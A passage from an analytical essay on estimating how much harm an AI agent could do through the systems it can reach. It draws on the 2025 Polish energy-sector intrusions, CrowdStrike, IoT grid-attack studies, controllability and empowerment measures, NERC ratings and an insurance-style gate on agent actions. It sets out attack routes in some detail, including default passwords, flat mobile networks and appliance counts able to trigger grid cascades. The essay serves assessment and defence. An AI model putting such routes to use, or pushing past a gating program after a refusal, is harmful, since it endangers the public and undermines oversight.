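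The equipment also varies greatly in importance, but a battery charger and the controller of a town's only well each add one to the total. About a fifth of the Modbus devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found gave some information about their make or model, and the second most common model among these was a controller for charging batteries from solar panels. Other protocols in the scan are for controlling the lights and heating in buildings.

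Interlocks make the count even less informative, because they can prevent an agent that controls all 40 pumps from overfilling any tank. An assessor would therefore need to know which effects the interlocks block as well as how many pumps the agent can reach.

Sometimes an attacker disables many systems, but other equipment makes up for the loss. On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer security incident team. Each farm feeds power into the grid through a substation, which normally has no staff. A small computer there passes readings and commands between the farm and the local grid operator.

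The hackers got in through devices that allowed remote access over the internet with only a password. CERT Polska notes that the industry often reuses accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password might have given access to many of them. The hackers then used factory-set passwords to damage equipment inside the substations. They loaded corrupted software onto some of the small computers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others.

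The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The hackers' access might have let them interrupt generation as well. According to CERT Polska, the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The farms still needed repairs, and the same loss might have mattered more to a grid with less spare capacity.

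### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

Researchers disagree about how many household appliances an attacker would need to control to black out a power grid. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes an attacker hijacking internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switching them all on at once.

At every moment, a grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers use. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. Automatic controls respond within seconds by adding power. But if the frequency falls too far first, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which reduces the supply even further.

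The grid can also fail even if the frequency holds. The extra current may overload a power line, which then disconnects. Its current shifts to other lines and may overload those too, which engineers call a cascading failure.

To study frequency, Soltan and colleagues used a small standard grid model with nine connection points and 315 megawatts of demand. When they raised demand by about 30 per cent, all the generators disconnected and the model grid shut down in less than ten seconds. To add that much demand, an attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners using one kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters using five kilowatts each.

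A detailed model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008 had 3,120 connection points and 21 gigawatts of demand. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade that disabled 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of demand. An attacker who raised demand in some places and lowered it in others could cut off almost as much with about 80,000 appliances.

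These results depended strongly on the state of the grid. In a model of the Polish grid from 2004, when its lines were less heavily loaded, the same 1 per cent rise disconnected one line and left nobody without power. Soltan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the grid's existing protections, so their simulated cascades might show only the worst case.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added those protections. The most important was load shedding, in which the grid automatically cuts off some customers, but not places such as hospitals, when the frequency falls too low. Their model cuts 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, and raises the total to 15 per cent at 58.9 hertz and 25 per cent at 58.3. It also lets an overloaded line keep working for a time that depends on the size of the overload, whereas Soltan and colleagues'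 model removes the line at once.

In the first test, demand rose by 15 per cent on the small nine-point model. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected, causing a complete blackout. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15 per cent of demand and then settled, with every generator and line still working.

They then used a model of a real regional grid in North America, which they had agreed not to name. The grid had more than 5,000 connection points and demand of about 82 gigawatts.

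| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Frequency fell to 59.875 hertz, and no protection had to act |
| 10% rise | Over 8 million | The grid cut 5% of demand, and no more lines became overloaded |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | The grid cut 25% of demand and began to split into regions with different frequencies |
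| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, and the frequency returned close to 60 hertz |

Huang and colleagues also considered an attacker who repeatedly raises and lowers demand to use up the load shedding. The attacker would need at least five rounds, and each round would cut off some of the hijacked appliances along with their owners. They concluded that an attacker would find it very hard to black out the whole grid. Their largest attacks would still do serious harm, since cutting 25 per cent of demand would leave millions of people without power.

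The sharpest disagreement is over the 1 per cent rise in demand. Huang and colleagues were surprised that such a small increase could bring down the Polish grid, because operators must normally be able to lose any single generator or line without disruption. The Texas grid, for example, keeps about 2,700 megawatts in reserve, and 1 per cent of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet this requirement.

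That criticism is persuasive for a well-run grid, but Huang and colleagues assumed that the operator follows the rule and that its protective equipment works. They acknowledge that some past blackouts began when a wrongly configured device failed to act. They also assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the grid, which a careful attacker might avoid.

Cardenas later helped to reopen the question in *MaDIoT 2.0*, written with Shekari and Beyah. The paper argues that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can mount more sophisticated attacks than the earlier studies considered. If that is right, read access to information about the grid could make the same number of appliances more dangerous.

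How much a given number of appliances can affect a grid depends on the grid's size and condition. In the Polish model, 210,000 air conditioners made up 1 per cent of demand, but in Huang and colleagues' large model the same number would make up about a quarter of 1 per cent.

### One connection that leads to many systems

The hackers who attacked the Polish wind farms also stopped a turbine at a power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people and was not on the public internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how they reached the plant from one of the wind farms.

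The wind farm's substation had a router with a SIM card for a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. The hackers used the router to search the network and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory-set password. That controller was also connected to the plant's internal control network.

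The hackers explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December they switched several controllers to "stop", which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treated the plant's water. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The plant at first blamed a mistake by contractors working there.

CERT Polska found that the controller had not been visible on the public internet, so a scan of internet addresses would have missed it. An inventory of the wind farm's connections might have listed the private network as a single item, without showing that it led to a turbine at another company's plant. CERT Polska found that this kind of network setting was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

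An account can give access to even more than a shared network does. On the same day, hackers attacked a larger heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. They had already gained control of the system that manages the plant's user accounts and office computers. Administrators use that system to send new settings to every computer at once, and the hackers used it to send out a program that destroys data. Security software detected and blocked the program. A count of accounts would have given an administrator's login the same weight as the login of someone who can open only their own email.

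### The CrowdStrike failure

Software suppliers have similar reach into their customers' computers. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The program has deep access to each computer, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new threat information over the internet.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so they could not download a fix. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and operations, and some television channels went off the air.

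Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That percentage understates the disruption because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that other people depend on. A passenger whose own laptop worked still could not fly if the airline's computers had failed.

CrowdStrike's update caused harm by accident, and the service that sent it did not control aircraft or hospital equipment. Sending the update was a non-binding write. If a company let a software agent publish such updates, an inventory might list one system the agent could write to, even though a single mistake could stop millions of computers.

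A flaw in a common product can also expose systems that have no link to each other to the same attack. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 controllers of one Rockwell Automation model whose software still had a serious flaw more than seven years after the flaw was disclosed. An attacker who learned to exploit it could try the same method on all of them, so counting the separate owners could overstate how many attack methods are needed.

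### Systems that no scan can find

Scans can miss equipment that an intruder could control through another machine. Rodda and Mavroudis found operators' screens that anyone on the internet could view. If such a screen accepts commands, an intruder could use it to operate a controller that the scan would not count because the controller has no internet connection of its own.

People can also carry software to equipment that has no outside connection. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant kept its control computers off the internet, and investigators believe the program reached them on USB drives. A count of the plant's internet connections would have suggested that outsiders could not reach its equipment.

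In other cases, software can affect equipment it never reaches. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline were only in its business network when staff shut down the pipeline. The water company's customer-desk agent isn't connected to the valve in Mill Lane, but it can get a contractor to close the valve.

### How few points can steer a network

Network theory helps explain why a few connections are sometimes enough to steer a large system and sometimes not. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási worked out how many nodes someone must control directly to steer a whole network. A node is any part of the network, such as a tank or a computer, and they called the nodes that must be controlled directly driver nodes. A network is controllable in the same sense as the pair of tanks in Kalman's test.

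To find the number of driver nodes, one chooses as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. If the network has N nodes and the largest possible choice has M links, the number of driver nodes is:

N_D = N − M, or 1 if N − M is zero.

Suppose five tanks stand in a row and each drains into the next. All four links satisfy the rule, so N_D = 5 − 4 = 1, and a pump on the first tank is enough. Now suppose one upper tank feeds four lower tanks. All four links start at the same tank, so only one of them can count, and N_D = 5 − 1 = 4. A single pump on the upper tank would raise the levels in the four lower tanks in fixed proportions. To set each level separately, the company would also need pumps on three of the lower tanks. Both systems have five tanks and four pipes, so counting the parts would not show how many pumps each one needs.

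Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to many real networks. The networks through which genes regulate each other needed direct control of about 80 per cent of their nodes, while several social networks needed far less. The nodes that needed direct control, called driver nodes, tended not to be the ones with the most links.

These figures depend on how each node is assumed to behave by itself. Cowan and colleagues (2012) showed in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that a single input is generally enough in principle to control a network if every node also changes in response to its own state. A tank that drains faster when it is fuller does this. If the four lower tanks drain at different rates, an operator could in theory bring them to any combination of levels by varying the flow from one pump. The number of driver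 nodes can therefore fall from four to one because of how the tanks drain, which a map of the pipes does not show.

Most harm also requires much less than full control. Someone who wants to flood the streets around all four lower tanks does not need to set each tank's level separately, because one pump on the upper tank may be enough. CrowdStrike's update could not steer each computer to a different state, but it did great damage by crashing them all. The number of driver nodes can therefore greatly overstate how many connections an attacker needs.

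A count of connected systems can also understate how many are needed for control in practice, because it ignores the effort involved. *Controllability metrics, limitations and algorithms for complex networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2014) measures effort as "control energy", the sum of the squares of all the inputs over time. For a broad class of stable networks, it proves that the energy needed to reach the most difficult states grows exponentially with network size if the number of control points stays fixed. To keep the energy within a fixed limit, the number of control points has to grow roughly in proportion to the network.

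Suppose, for example, that six nodes are connected in a row and each passes on only a tenth of the signal it receives. To change the last node by one unit, an operator who controls only the first must put in 100,000 units, because the signal shrinks tenfold at each of the five links. The control energy is the square of the input, or 10 billion. If the operator can also control the fourth node, no node is more than two links from an input, so 100 units are enough to change any one node by one unit, and the energy is at most 10,000.

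According to the driver-node formula, the first node alone is enough to control this network. But in practice the first node could not control the last one, because no ordinary pump could deliver 100,000 times the flow it was meant to change.

The exponential result concerns the states that are hardest to reach, and an attacker may be content with an easier one. It also applies to networks in which disturbances die away, whereas in a heavily loaded power grid they can grow for a while, as each line that fails pushes more current onto the rest. Computers can also copy a file perfectly any number of times, so CrowdStrike's faulty update was as harmful to the last computer that received it as to the first.

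## Measuring leverage by effect

An assessor who wants to know how much an agent could do, and not just how many systems it connects to, can estimate the effect of each connection and add up the results. For equipment, the effect depends on the chance that the equipment obeys a command (p), the capacity the command changes (c) and the time until someone reverses the change (t). The agent's leverage, L, is then a sum over all its connections:

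L = Σ (p × c × t)

This is an illustration, not an established standard.

### Thermostats and a power plant

In an example with invented numbers, one agent can send commands to 100,000 home thermostats. Forty per cent of them respond, each by switching on a 1-kilowatt heater, and the owners switch the heaters off after half an hour. Another agent has one connection to a power plant and can shut down 500 megawatts of generation for two hours. A third can read a million live feeds from electricity meters but cannot change anything.

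| Agent | Connections | Chance of obeying | Capacity per connection | Time until reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats | 100,000 | 0.4 | 1 kW | 0.5 hours | 20 MWh |
| Power plant | 1 | 1 | 500 MW | 2 hours | 1,000 MWh |
| Meter feeds | 1,000,000 | Not applicable | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |

The thermostats have 100,000 times as many connections as the plant, but the plant's summed effect is 50 times theirs. The meter feeds have the most connections and no direct effect.

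The plant's lead depends heavily on the assumption that it always responds to commands. If the chance were only 2 per cent, perhaps because an operator usually blocks such commands, the plant would also score 20 megawatt-hours. The two agents would still be dangerous in different ways. If each thermostat responds independently, the thermostat agent gets very close to 20 megawatt-hours every time. The plant agent gets 1,000 megawatt-hours in, on average, one attempt in 50 and nothing in the rest.

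### Errors in the sum

The sum ignores thresholds, such as the Texas grid's reserve of about 2,700 megawatts. Losing 3,000 megawatts for one minute is only 50 megawatt-hours, but it exceeds the reserve and might force the operator to cut off customers. Losing 40 megawatts for 25 hours is 1,000 megawatt-hours, but customers might never notice. An assessor should also compare the largest change an agent can make at one moment with what the system can absorb. In Texas, neither the thermostats (40 megawatts) nor the plant (500 megawatts) on its own would use up the reserve.

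The average also hides failures with a common cause, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. Suppose all 100,000 thermostats share one password, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it still works. The agent then controls either every thermostat or none. The average is still 20 megawatt-hours, but a small grid with 60 megawatts in reserve could cope with 40,000 heaters but not 100,000.

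Indirect effects are harder to include. The agent with the meter feeds scores zero, although it could learn when the grid is short of power and tell someone who wants to attack the grid. It might also find a way from the meters to the plant. An assessor could add that route to the sum with its own probability. Even a one in ten chance of gaining control of the plant would add 100 megawatt-hours, five times the thermostats' score. But the assessor has to think of the route first, and the owners of the Polish heat and power plant apparently had not thought of a wind farm's router as a possible route.

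It seems better to keep separate totals for energy, money and privacy, because they have no common unit and converting everything into pounds would require a disputable price for each leaked address. At the water company, the control-room agent might be able to pump 50 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, which would add up to 200 cubic metres over the four hours before anyone checks. The purchasing agent could waste £7,000, because it has a daily limit of £1,000 and its spending is reviewed weekly. The customer-desk agent could expose 30,000 people's accounts.

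The time term, t, also causes a problem when a harm is permanent. Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so t is infinite, and the formula would give one leaked address an infinite score. For permanent harms, the assessor has to drop t and count the harm itself.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring an agent's control by its empowerment, the largest amount of information that can flow from its actions to its later observations. They wanted a measure that would apply to "any sensorimotor apparatus" without a new scoring function for each case. It needs no list of harms and no common unit for them. The efficacy matrix uses the same idea.

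In symbols, A is the agent's action, S is what its sensor reads afterwards, and p(a) is how often the agent chooses each action:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all choices of p(a), of I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the action and the reading. It measures, in bits, how much someone who sees only the reading learns about which action the agent took. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

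Suppose the control-room agent can run a pump at four speeds, and each produces a different water level an hour later. If the agent chooses the speeds equally often, an observer can tell from the level which one it chose. Identifying one of four equally likely speeds takes two yes-or-no questions, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If an interlock keeps the water at the same level whatever the agent does, an observer can learn nothing about the choice from the level, and the empowerment is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general rule that an agent has zero empowerment when all its actions lead to the same next state.

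Unreliable equipment lowers the score disproportionately. An agent that can start a pump or leave it off scores 1 bit if the pump always obeys. If the pump obeys a start command only half the time, the score falls by more than half, because an unchanged level could mean either that the agent did nothing or that the pump failed. The agent does best by sending the start command 40 per cent of the time, so the level rises in 20 per cent of cases. The uncertainty about the level is then about 0.72 bits, but 0.40 of that comes from the pump's unreliability, which leaves the agent a score of about 0.32 bits.

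The score also depends on the agent's starting state. If an interlock allows all four speeds when the tank is half empty but none when it is full, the agent scores 2 bits in the first state and zero in the second. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a "context-dependent" version of empowerment for such cases, because the general version does not account for how the influence of actions varies between states.

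Empowerment also depends on which observations are included. Klyubin and colleagues considered a sequence of actions and the state at its end. Suppose the agent decides in advance whether to run the pump in each of the next three hours, and little water drains away in that time. There are eight possible sequences, but the final level depends only on whether the pump ran for zero, one, two or three hours, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If the agent also sees the level every hour, it can tell all eight sequences apart and has 3 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that covers the whole path. Its upper limit is the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions, which here is 3 × log₂ 2, or 3 bits.

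In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the "sensor" is a mathematical choice of which parts of the future state count, so an assessor can choose what to measure. For the water company, that could be the depth of water in the street, whether or not the agent can see it. The same approach would also cover an adviser whose recommendations operators always follow but who never learns the results.

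Empowerment suits the idea of leverage in one important respect, because it measures what an agent could change rather than what it does change. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses this point. An agent that controls a pump and always uses it sensibly has the same empowerment as one that uses it recklessly.

The serious objection is that bits do not measure the size or harm of an effect. A switch for a lamp and a switch for a dam's gate each give 1 bit, while a lamp with four brightness settings gives 2. Empowerment can also repeat the error of counting connections. If the same 40,000 of the thermostats always respond and the agent can observe each one, it has 40,000 bits, while an agent that can only turn the power plant on or off has 1. If the first agent can observe only how many heaters are on, its score drops to about 15 bits, though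 it can affect the grid just as much. An assessor could weight each outcome by its harm, but would then again need the list of harms and the common unit that empowerment was meant to avoid.

### The North American grid rules

Electricity regulators already classify computer systems by the effect they could have. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approves them. One of these standards, CIP-002, requires companies to give each system that runs their equipment a rating of low, medium or high impact. The rating determines which security measures they must take.

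FERC approved the latest version in March 2026. It should take effect in 2028, judging by the timetable for related standards in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's *CIP-002-8* sets several thresholds, including these:

| What the computer system serves | Threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A control centre that balances supply and demand | 3,000 MW of generation | High |
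| A group of generating units at one plant | 1,500 MW, affected within 15 minutes | Medium |
| Automatic disconnection of customers under one control system | 300 MW | Medium |
| A substation with links to at least three others | More than 3,000 points for its power lines | Medium |

The points are used instead of megawatts where power only passes through. A line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and one of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation with three 345-kilovolt lines to three other substations has 3,900 points and rates medium. One with four 230-kilovolt lines has more lines but only 2,800 points, so it does not qualify under this rule.

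Under the rule for power plants, a control system's rating depends on which equipment shares it. Suppose a plant has four units of 500 megawatts each. If one system can disrupt all four within 15 minutes, that system rates medium. If each unit has its own controller, none of the controllers rates medium under this rule, because none can affect 1,500 megawatts. The plant's total output is the same in both cases, but an intruder who takes over one controller can disrupt much less of that output in the second.

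CIP-002 uses only the capacity at stake from the leverage sum. It leaves out the chance that an intruder's command succeeds and how long the effect lasts, since the 15 minutes refer to how soon the harm begins. Under NERC's definitions, companies must also ignore backup equipment when they judge the harm. This is reasonable for deciding what to protect, because an attacker may disable the backup too, but it makes the ratings a poor forecast of actual damage. The 500-megawatt plant in the earlier example falls below the 1,500-megawatt line and might be rated low, unless grid planners had designated it as essential.

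The thresholds are also rough. NERC set one at 6,000 points for some control centres that run transmission lines. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes the field test behind it, in which NERC examined 22 organisations above and below the threshold under a range of conditions. None showed an effect on the grid serious enough to merit a medium rating. The points are easy to add up, but on this evidence they do not closely track harm.

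FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) also reports that some companies had left small generators out of their capacity totals. It describes operators who ran more than 500 small generators with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt. Many of the small generators that auditors found were below 10 megavolt-amperes, but a control centre that runs 1,500 megawatts should be rated medium impact however small its individual generators are.

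The following year's audits found a similar problem across company boundaries. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that outside firms and affiliates controlled several operators' generators from a single point. The combined generation met the medium threshold, but each operator had considered only its own share and rated itself low. If five operators had 400 megawatts each, an agent at the shared control point could reach 2,000 megawatts through systems all rated low.

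Auditors also found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks these standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools' access, though their methods varied. A grid company could make a first estimate of an agent's leverage by giving the agent the existing rating of the most important system it can command.

### Scores borrowed from occupations

The capacity of most agent tools can't be measured in megawatts, but Stein's job-based ratings of public tools offer a substitute. The ratings come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which scores the impact of decisions in each job from 0 to 100. Stein treated a score below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

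By this method, software testing is low stakes, website building is medium and financial trading is high. The scores let an assessor compare very different tools with little effort and without access to anyone's systems. Stein combined them with download figures to show where high-stakes tools were widely used.

But the score describes a job rather than a particular connection, so it doesn't distinguish a trading tool with a £10 limit from one with a £10 million limit. It also assumes a person's pace of work. Stein's examples of low-stakes tools include one that grades students in bulk, which could give thousands of people the wrong mark before a teacher noticed. Another configures agents' connections to tools, and a mistake there could give an agent control of something it was never supposed to reach.

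### Pricing each action for insurance

The price of insuring an agent can change with each action it attempts. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a program that stands between an agent and its tools and charges a toll for risky actions. The operator first sets aside a reserve for possible losses. When the agent proposes an action, the program compares it with a safe alternative and cautiously estimates the extra risk. The action goes ahead only if the remaining reserve covers the toll.

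Suppose the reserve is £1,000 and each large refund carries a toll of £400. The first two refunds go through and leave £200. That is too little to cover the third, so the program sends it to a person for approval, even though it is no riskier than the others. An ordinary permission would have allowed all three or none.

Chen sorts actions into seven classes, using the technical details of the tool call and not the agent's own description of it.

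| Class | What happens if the program does not allow the action |
|---|---|
| Read only | Always allowed, with no toll |
| Add a record | Always allowed, with no toll |
| Payment up to a fixed cap | Always allowed, with no toll |
| Change a record reversibly | The program works out the change but does not make it |
| Destroy a record | The program logs the proposal |
| Payment above the cap | A person receives a draft to approve |
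| Commit an outside party | A person takes over the decision |

Chen tested the system on database changes, customer refunds, and records of agents doing simulated retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to let through half of the agents' risky authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference. In a live test with three models and a real database, the program prevented losses at a low budget. Some models proposed more further risky actions after a refusal than others did, so the same permissions could require a larger reserve for those models. Chen's measure therefore depends partly on how an agent behaves, whereas empowerment depends only on what the agent could do.

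Reading has no toll, though Chen gives it a separate budget. That budget would have to reflect how sensitive the data is, because a single disclosure can do more harm than many refunds. Changes to permissions are another weak point. A change that someone can undo seems to belong with ordinary reversible edits, but Hsu and colleagues rank it above every payment because of what an agent could do before anyone undoes it.

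The proposal works least well for binding transactions. Chen holds that no budget can assign a value to an obligation to an outside party, because the program cannot cancel it unilaterally. An order for chlorine commits the supplier as well as the water company, so the program would always have to refer it to a person. This rule is safe, but it removes much of the reason for having a purchasing agent. It is also unnecessarily strict for routine orders, since a company can often estimate the cost of returning the goods or cancelling.

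### The data each measure needs

| Measure | Unit | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage sum | Energy, water, money or people | The share of commands that succeed, the capacity behind each connection, and how long reversal takes |
| Empowerment | Bits | The probability of each outcome after each action, and a choice of what to observe |
| CIP-002 | Megawatts or points | Plants' highest output in the past year, line voltages, and which equipment shares a control system |
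| Occupational score | 0 to 100 | A description of the tool and the ratings of matching jobs |
| Chen's toll | Reserve capital | The details of each action, its safe alternative, and an estimate of the possible loss |

Grid companies have most of the data for CIP-002, but their lists can fall out of date. Ampyx Cyber reports that one company ran new generation above the threshold for more than a year before registering. Empowerment is practical to calculate for a pump with four speeds but much harder for an agent with a browser, because nobody could list all its possible actions. *Efficient Empowerment* describes the standard calculation as too slow for a working robot and proposes a faster approximation. Setting Chen's tolls requires estimating losses from actions that agents have only recently begun to take, so early prices may be little better than guesses.

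Capacity is usually the easiest part of the leverage sum to find, since a pump's rating is printed on its casing. The chance that a command succeeds is harder to find because someone has to send one, and an outside researcher cannot safely do that to a working pump. The water company could run the test during planned maintenance, having the agent start a pump while an engineer stands by and the night shift has not been warned. It could then time how long the staff take to notice and switch the pump off.
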